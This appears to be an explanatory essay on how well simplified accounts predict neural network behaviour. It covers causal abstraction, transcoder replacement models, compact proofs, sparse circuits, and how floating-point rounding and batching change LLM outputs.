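Suppose the chip runs on 1 volt. Its circuits treat any input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as a 1, and voltages in between have no assigned meaning. If the adder's two input wires are at 0.82 and 0.94 volts, it computes 1 + 1 and outputs 10, which is binary for two. Changing the first wire's voltage to 0.71 or 0.99 leaves the answer at 10. Changing it to 0.25 makes the calculation 0 + 1, so the answer becomes 01.

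In Woodward's terms, L is the pair of voltages, U is the pair of bits and E is the sum. The voltages matter, since lowering one from 0.82 to 0.25 volts changes the sum. But if both bits are held at 1, each voltage can vary between just over 0.7 volts and 1 volt without changing the sum. The voltages are therefore conditionally irrelevant to the sum, given the bits.

Even with these bands, small disturbances could add up over a long computation as signals pass from one gate (a small circuit that performs one logical step) to the next. To prevent this, designers make each gate's output cleaner than its input has to be. In this chip, a gate might output less than 0.1 volts for a 0 and more than 0.9 volts for a 1, so a gate that receives a marginal 0.72 volts still outputs more than 0.9. A disturbance would have to shift the voltage by more than 0.2 volts between two gates to change a bit, and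 the next gate removes any smaller shift.

Wires pass through voltages that represent neither 0 nor 1 whenever they switch. A clock signal delays storage until the voltages settle, so these fast changes die out before they can affect the stored values.

The protection depends steeply on the size of the margin. If the noise on a wire follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 volts, a margin of 0.2 volts is ten standard deviations, and the chance that noise exceeds it in the harmful direction on any one reading is about 1 in $10^{23}$. With half the margin, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. Real disturbances don't all follow a bell curve, but the calculation shows why hardware detail hardly ever matters on a healthy digital chip, and why a modest drop in the supply voltage can cause errors. Woodward says that physicists can separate levels when "nature is kind", but chip designers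 can build the separation in.

Now suppose a particle strike pulls one of the adder's wires from 0.9 volts to 0.2 just before the adder reads it. Just before the strike, this chip held the same bits as an undisturbed one, but the two go on to compute different sums. Because the struck chip was in a deviant microstate, the rule that takes one set of bits to the next fails at that step, and the bits don't predict the result. After that, 0.2 volts is a valid 0, and the rest of the computation again depends only on the bits.

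A weak transistor can cause a more lasting problem. If it leaves a wire at 0.5 volts, the next gate may read a 0 when the chip is cool and a 1 when it is hot. Two gates attached to the same wire may even read different values. The wire then has no definite bit, and predicting the sum requires the voltage, the temperature and the characteristics of each gate. A circuit stuck at 0 is much easier to deal with, because the bits still determine what happens, though by a different rule.

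### Causal abstraction

Conditional irrelevance is about a single outcome, but a description of the algorithm a network has learned also includes intermediate steps. Causal abstraction is a stricter condition that covers those steps too.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare a detailed model of a system with a simpler one. Each model has variables, equations that define how the variables depend on one another, and a set of allowed interventions. A map called τ (tau) translates every state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. It also determines a second map, ω (omega), which translates interventions.

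There are then two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. The first is to intervene in the detailed model, let it run, and translate the final state with τ. The second is to translate the intervention with ω, make it in the simple model, and let that run. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always end in the same place. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, state the condition in a form close to this:

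$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_{\mathcal U}(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

Here $M_L(u,i)$ is the state that the detailed model reaches with input $u$ and intervention $i$, $M_H$ is defined the same way for the simple model, and $\tau_{\mathcal U}$ translates the inputs.

Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier and looser definition, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other. This happens when one considers only one input, allows no interventions, and maps every state of one model to whatever state the other reaches. They rule out such cases by deriving the map ω from τ and requiring τ to cover every state of the simple model.

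Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as the theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The 2021 paper illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. A tiny network for the same task could have three neurons in its middle layer:

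$$h_1 = 2x + y, \qquad h_2 = y, \qquad h_3 = z$$

$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 + h_3$$

The output is always x + y + z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The map for this hypothesis computes S from the first two neurons as $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ and z from the third.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues test such hypotheses with interchange interventions, in which they run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. With the input (1, 3, 5), the three neurons have activations 5, 3 and 5, and the output is 9. With the input (4, 2, 7), they have activations 10, 2 and 7, and the output is 13. If a researcher runs the network on the first input but replaces the first two activations with 10 and 2, the output is 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. The matching intervention in the algorithm replaces S with its value from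 the second input, 6, and gives 6 + 5 = 11. The two results are equal, as they would be for any other pair of inputs.

A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes T = y + z and then adds x. This also gives the right sum every time, so ordinary testing can't rule it out. The obvious map takes T from the second and third neurons and x from the first. If the researcher replaces the second and third activations with 2 and 7, the rival algorithm predicts 1 + 9 = 10, but the network outputs 2.5 + 1 + 7 = 10.5. The hypothesis fails under this map because the first neuron also carries part of y.

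Digital circuits fit the same framework, with τ mapping each voltage band to a bit. Forcing a wire from 0.9 to 0.2 volts corresponds to changing a bit from 1 to 0, and either change leads to the same later bits. Researchers can therefore study bit flips by editing numbers in software instead of exposing a chip to a particle beam. An intervention that leaves a wire at 0.5 volts has no corresponding bit change, because τ assigns no bit to that voltage.

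### Approximate matches and the triviality objection

We can't expect exact agreement from most scientific models. Beckers and colleagues give the example of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. An earlier study condensed wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across a grid of locations into two variables, one for the wind and one for the sea. One state of the sea variable matched what climate scientists normally call El Niño. The simple model's predictions were informative but only approximately right, and Beckers and colleagues extend the definition of abstraction to cover such cases.

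The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to each layer of GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The paper compares five hypotheses about each layer: that the network has added nothing yet, that it has added one of the three possible pairs, or that it has added all three numbers. These scores are averages, so they can't show alone whether the mismatches are scattered or concentrated on a few kinds of input.

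A more serious problem is that the score depends on how flexible the map is allowed to be. Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first re-describe a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and then match parts of the new description to the algorithm's variables. Usually they allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

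- The possible inputs can be listed (there may be infinitely many).
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because every input produces unique activations in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can determine the input from those activations, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and find activations that produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption almost certainly holds for newly initialised transformers (the type of network behind most language models), but their argument uses real-valued weights and activations, so it is about the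 exact function. With rounding, two inputs could have the same activations.

Their experiments show that this can also happen in practice. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. They tested it on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random and they clearly weren't following it.

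Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple type of abstract computer) if the mapping from the object's physical states to the automaton's states is permissive enough.

Two of the findings suggest ways to reduce the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its perfect score did not carry over and it did badly. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's own success at the task much more closely. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps reveal what the network really does, but they say they can't justify it formally, and they note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. They advise deciding case by case how complex a map to allow. At a minimum,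 a convincing result seems to need a test on new inputs.

The objection is much weaker against digital circuits. Designers fix the voltage bands before the chip computes anything, regardless of the input or the desired answer. If an engineer could choose a new map from voltages to bits for each calculation, she could describe a broken adder as a working one, but fixed bands prevent this. The claim that a chip correctly executed a program is therefore better supported than the claim that a network follows a particular human-readable algorithm, even though both have the same logical form.

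### Analog chips

Some experimental AI chips do not use the bands. In a common design, a tiny device stores each weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies an input as a voltage, and by Ohm's law the current through the device is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into a shared wire add up, so the wire carries a weighted sum, which is the main operation in a neural network. The chip never has to fetch the weights from a separate memory, which can save a lot of energy.

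The drawback of analog circuits is that every small change in current changes the number it represents. A digital circuit treats 0.82 and 0.83 volts as the same bit, but in an analog circuit two slightly different currents represent different products, and nothing restores them to a standard value before they are added. If each product carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the noise in the sum of a thousand products has a standard deviation of about 0.95, because it grows with the square root of the number of terms. Converting the sum to a digital number later removes only differences too small to change the rounded result.

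So conditional irrelevance fails for the exact outputs even when every device works as designed. Two runs with the same weights and inputs can produce different sums, and predicting either sum exactly requires knowing the conductances at the time of that run. Someone who has measured the noise can still use the weights to predict a range of likely outputs.

In *Accurate Deep Neural Network Inference Using Computational Phase-Change Memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues measured how much this matters for one image classifier. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts electricity well when its atoms form an orderly crystal and badly when they are disordered. The researchers stored each of the network's 361,722 weights as the difference in conductance between two phase-change devices. The network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.7% accuracy, which was not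 appreciably worse than the digital version, and stayed above 93.5% for a day.

To achieve that stability, the researchers added random noise to the weights during training, so that the network learned to tolerate it, and adjusted some of the network's other settings to compensate as the conductances drifted. Overall accuracy was then nearly independent of how the individual devices behaved, but the exact scores for any one photograph still depended on them.

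## How well simplified accounts predict a network

Even on perfect hardware, a human-readable description of a network can lead to a wrong prediction because it leaves out part of what the weights do. A full trace leaves out nothing, since it lists every multiplication and addition the network performs on one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. It is never wrong, but only because producing it requires running the network. For a model with a billion weights, the trace would list about a billion multiplications for every token of the Paris prompt without referring to France or capitals, and it would not help predict the output for another prompt.

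The opposite extreme is a one-line summary, such as "the model recalls the capital of the country in the prompt". This covers hundreds of prompts and is easy to understand, but it doesn't predict what the model will do if the user misspells the country, or if the country has recently moved its capital.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that researchers can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The precision they need depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can work with a rougher account than someone who wants to guarantee it.

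### Scoring an account

Researchers often test an account by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and seeing what changes. Suppose an account attributes a behaviour to 40 neurons. A researcher can disable all the other neurons and check whether the network still performs the task, which tests whether the 40 are sufficient. She can also disable only the 40 and check whether performance collapses, which tests whether they are necessary. She disables a neuron by setting its activation to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs (mean ablation).

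The online post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a standard formula for the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to the full model $M$:

$$|F(C) - F(M)|$$

Here $F$ measures performance on the task, and a small gap means the circuit performs about as well as the whole network. But $F$ is usually an average, so errors can cancel. For example, the full network might give the right answer a logit margin of 2 on each of two prompts, while the circuit alone gives margins of 5 and −1. Both average 2, so the gap is zero, but the circuit gets the second prompt wrong.

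Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement behavioural faithfulness, because it concerns only outputs. Their own standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the steps of the account to match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is similar to causal abstraction. Researchers can test the match more directly by running the network with part of it replaced by the account.

Researchers can also use the account to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such predictions make an interpretation useful for fixing a model. In its example, a translation system might use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Repeating the analysis supports both interpretations, so researchers can tell which one to act on only by testing their different predictions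 about unusual inputs.

Researchers have not agreed on one test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, proposes a common framework for scoring claims on five dimensions.

### Rebuilding and replacing parts of a network

Rabiza cites hand-built curve detectors, an early test of whether a simplified account is good enough to reconstruct part of a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand, based on how the image classifier InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. On synthetic curves, the hand-built neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. A serious misunderstanding of the circuit would probably have produced the wrong responses. But the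 comparison covers only one family of neurons and one kind of drawing, which is much less than predicting how the classifier labels photographs.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a substitute for a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually an MLP, which processes each token's information separately. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, consists of millions of features, of which only a small number are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

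When the largest transcoder tested, which had 10 million features, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

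The mismatches arise partly because errors build up. The transcoder reproduced the MLP outputs with an average normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. Each layer of the replacement model also passes slightly wrong activations to the next, so the features there receive inputs unlike those in training.

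To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues put the missing part back. If $y$ is the original MLP output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's version, they add an error term $\varepsilon$ so that

$$y = \hat{y} + \varepsilon$$

The researchers also freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this match is no evidence for the account, because the researchers had to run the original model to calculate the error terms $\varepsilon$. The account explains less when more of the computation is left to the error terms. In one test, a user asked for a program to search for passwords, in a request with scrambled letters. The model refused, but the account of how it processed the scrambled text consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal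 came from.

Freezing attention also hides some important steps. When the model chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the account included a feature that responds to the correct option but didn't explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

A better test of the corrected model is to make the same change to activations in both it and the original, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The researchers also ranked pairs of features by how strongly one should influence the other, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. So the method predicts fairly well which features matter to each other, but it predicts the exact size of distant effects poorly.

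These scores are all for accounts that no person could read. The 50% figure is for a replacement with millions of features. For a single prompt, the researchers typically cut the number of nodes in the diagram by a factor of ten, which lost about 20% of the behaviour explained, and then highlighted the parts they found most interesting. They deliberately did not measure how much the highlighted parts explain by themselves. Labels add another source of error. Even for sums of two numbers below 100, checking features on all 10,000 pairs showed that the researchers had mislabelled some from examples alone. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

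Some later replacement models score much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion weights. But it tested prompts from its own tasks, without the filter for hard tokens, so the score doesn't mean that replacement models have become twice as accurate. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and compared the results on 512 prompts. The new images kept the overall composition and the positions of objects but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image classifiers performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only late layers but worse when they replaced every layer, which fits the explanation that errors accumulate.

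It is also unclear how much transcoders improve on a model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better on all their measures than a baseline that kept only strongly active neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), however, measured how well six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models and neuron-based substitutes reproduce the effect of small changes in their input. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 points lower.

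### Proofs built from explanations

A simplified account could also support a mathematical guarantee of a network's performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check in full, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

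Gross and colleagues found that all the models work much the same way. A single attention step gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, the number 50 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 50.

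The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is much closer. The 50 gets 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share 47%. On the models' average figures, copying favours 50 over 49 by a logit margin of only about 1.5. The account ignores a direct path from the last number to the output, and that path's contributions to the logits are about 2.5 in size, so someone who knew only the account would predict 50 but couldn't be sure.

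A proof starts from the weights and calculates a minimum accuracy over all inputs. Wherever the simplified account leaves something unexplained, the proof must use the worst case. Checking every input requires no understanding of the network, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. The more of the account a proof uses, the fewer cases it has to check. One proof, for example, covers every input by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also treat many of the smaller numbers as a group and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

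| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and bound parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

Some proofs that simplified the network further guaranteed an accuracy of only about 30%. These figures are averages over the 151 models. The further simplification lowered the accuracy that could be proved, while the models' actual accuracy stayed the same.

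The account does much better when tested by ablation. It also ignores the effect of a number's position on attention, and when Gross and colleagues set that effect to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The omitted parts do little harm in practice because their effects rarely all push the same way. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each shift a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this as a major obstacle to short proofs, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

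The guarantees reflect the quality of the account. Among proofs of similar length that used the same approximation, the guarantee was generally stronger for models that the approximation fit more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since extended the method to networks that perform modular addition (as on a clock face) and related operations. The method is still impractical for large models, mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes generating them from crosscoders, which, like transcoders, break activations down into features.

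### Networks trained to be readable

If ordinary networks are too tangled to describe briefly, researchers can instead train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

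They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

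A circuit with nine connections fully explains how the model handles quotation marks, down to individual weights. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects its type. An attention step then finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

The researchers could also use a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model must close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the circuit can miss a nested list. With a made-up threshold of 0.1, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, and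 the model closes only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would fool the model, and they did. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment also led the model to close a simple list with two brackets. The researchers confirmed the nested-list failure in the full network as well as in the isolated circuit, and it also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone relying on a summary such as "the model counts brackets" would have wrongly predicted that the model would answer correctly in all these cases.

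However, Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they chose those three because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they don't expect to build a state-of-the-art model this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

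### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers have also tried to predict less specific things about larger or more varied sets of models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer would be correct, which is useful but less informative than predicting the answer itself. On unfamiliar kinds of input, predictions based on internal variables that cause the model's behaviour did better than those based on features chosen without regard to cause.

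An explanation can predict a network's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many small models to judge sequences of parentheses. The training examples fit two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring every parenthesis to be properly paired. The sequence "())(" distinguishes the rules because it satisfies only the first. Models with a certain type of attention head usually applied the pairing rule to new sequences. In one version of the experiment, though, disabling those heads didn't change the models' behaviour, so the heads predicted it without causing it.

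Prediction is still at an early stage for stronger models on hard problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants must use a model's internals to predict whether a model that solves a problem correctly will also solve most altered versions of it. Before the competition opened, the organisers tested two simple baselines on a model with about 8 billion weights. A classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the question was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Both methods look for statistical patterns and don't describe how the model solves the problems.

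### Compared with rounding and hardware faults

Each rounding error is much smaller than these omissions. Storing a number in bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, whereas the transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average error of 11.5%. The comparison is rough because a network rounds many times and the two percentages measure different things. Comparing effects on outputs is more informative. Replacing the MLPs changed the top token on half of the harder prompts, and a number format that did that would be useless for running the model.

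A hardware fault can cause a very large error, since one flipped bit can make a weight enormous, but most runs have no such fault. Suppose, for illustration, that an account predicts the wrong answer to 5% of prompts and that faulty hardware spoils 1 answer in 100,000. In a million prompts, the account is wrong about 50,000 answers because of the algorithmic detail it leaves out and about 10 because of the hardware. At rates like these, the missing detail is by far the larger problem for questions about what a model will generally do, such as which requests it refuses or where its arithmetic fails.

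The weights alone can't explain why a model printed "Paris" on Monday and "Lyon" on Tuesday, because they were the same on both days. Even a perfect account of the weights may also fail to predict the output when two tokens are nearly tied. If their logits are 0.01 apart, the account can identify which is higher in exact arithmetic, but rounding may affect which token the software prints.

The balance also depends on how good the account is. Gross and colleagues could check all 16.8 million inputs to their small networks, so no algorithmic detail was missing. They still needed a separate part of the proof to cover the difference between floating-point and real numbers.

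## Rounding and the order of arithmetic

Gross and colleagues needed that extra part of their proof because rounding makes even a correctly working computer deviate slightly from the exact function. A language model selects one token at each step, so a tiny difference in the scores can change a word and everything after it.

### Why the order of addition matters

A bfloat16 number has only seven fraction bits, so between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right and stores each result in bfloat16. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

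$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

Floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers that sum to exactly zero. A short program shuffled and added them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

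AI chips usually keep the running total in float32, which has 23 fraction bits, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. This makes the intermediate rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller than they would be in bfloat16. But if two slightly different totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the stored results still differ by a full bfloat16 step, and that difference carries into later layers.

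### When rounding changes a token

Near 20, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the exact function gives two tokens logits of 20.05 and 20.02, both round to 20.0 and tie. The software then picks a token by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so the exact function no longer determines the choice. If a different order of addition raises the second logit from 20.02 to 20.07, it passes the midpoint of 20.0625 and rounds up to 20.125, so the software picks the second token.

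More generally, let token $a$ lead token $b$ in one computation, with logits $z_a$ and $z_b$, and let a second computation change these logits by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$. Token $b$ overtakes token $a$ exactly when

$$\delta_b - \delta_a > z_a - z_b$$

The right-hand side is the logit margin if $b$ is the runner-up. A disturbance that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large it is.

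In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state this condition for a whole vocabulary and test how well it explains real cases. They ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 maths problems in bfloat16 and in float16, another 16-bit format, with ten fraction bits. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, yet 59 of the 100 texts differed between formats. Where two texts split, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the tokens were exactly tied. At comparable points in the texts that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. The rounding error from earlier layers was about the same size in both groups, so whether a token changed depended mainly on the margin.

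The typical change in a logit was 0.026, so the typical change in the gap between two logits was about 0.037. The "Paris" example had a margin of 2.5, nearly 70 times that. Someone who knows the exact logits can therefore predict that "Paris" will remain the top token despite these changes.

After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests to an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

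Longer texts also have more chances to diverge. If each token independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would stay the same 82% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer would do so only 14% of the time. Some tokens are more likely to change than others, but the example shows how rare changes to single tokens can make exact text hard to predict.

### How other users' requests affect the rounding

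On a shared server, the order of addition depends on how busy the server is:

1. The number of incoming requests determines how many the server processes together in a batch.
2. The software chooses a kernel, or a kernel's settings, to suit the batch size. A large batch contains enough separate sums to keep all the chip's cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add up their partial results.
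3. Splitting a sum changes its order and therefore its rounding. One core that adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gets 256. If one core takes the 256 and another takes both 1s, the combined result is 258.
4. The logits shift slightly, and a near-tie may go the other way.

The kernels that language models use to generate text normally fix the order of arithmetic for a given batch size, so the timing of individual cores does not affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produce identical bits each time. A common explanation nevertheless attributes the varying order to the timing of parallel processes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes thread scheduling as the source.

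*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception in which identical reruns on one type of NVIDIA system matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and every position matched when that routine was disabled.

When two tokens are nearly tied, a change in server load can therefore make a model print "Paris" on Monday and "Lyon" on Tuesday without any hardware fault. The specified program takes the whole batch as its input and gives the same output for the same batch, so a user who knows only their own prompt is missing part of the input. To predict the result, they would need to know the number format, the kernels and the batch, but not the chip's voltages or condition.

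Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the highest-scoring token. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

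The size of the effect also depends on details that researchers might not think to report. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's margins when it processed texts alone and in batches. With 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With 512-token texts, none of the batch sizes tested changed any margins. A researcher who tested only 512-token texts could wrongly conclude that the model's output never depends on batch size.

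### Removing the dependence on the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The simplest way to achieve this is to use one configuration for all batch sizes and accept some idle cores. Attention is harder because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and for a long text this work has to be split across several cores. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number of pieces the next. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the piece size. If it is 256 tokens, for example, 1,000 tokens are divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

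With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but these kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted these kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode in another popular serving program and recommends it for debugging, among other uses. Gond and colleagues found that if just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed reproducible output, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. They propose instead to generate text with the fast kernels,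 recompute it in blocks of a fixed size, and discard any tokens that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no corrections.

More recent systems have reduced the slowdown considerably. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that batch-invariant kernels aren't enough if the software still uses the batch to decide which kernel to run. Their system fixes those decisions in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, used in both training and serving the model.

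### Different chips and number formats

Batch-invariant kernels don't ensure that different types of chip produce the same results, because each type may need its own kernels and orders of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They repeated the tests in three number formats. The software always picked the highest-scoring token.

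The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning.

| Number format | Fraction bits | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| float16 | 10 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| float32 | 23 | 0 | 0.12 |

On a 30-problem test, 9.15 percentage points is fewer than three problems, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. On MATH500, accuracy varied by only about five problems in 500. The exact text varied far more. In bfloat16, it differed between settings for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in float32.

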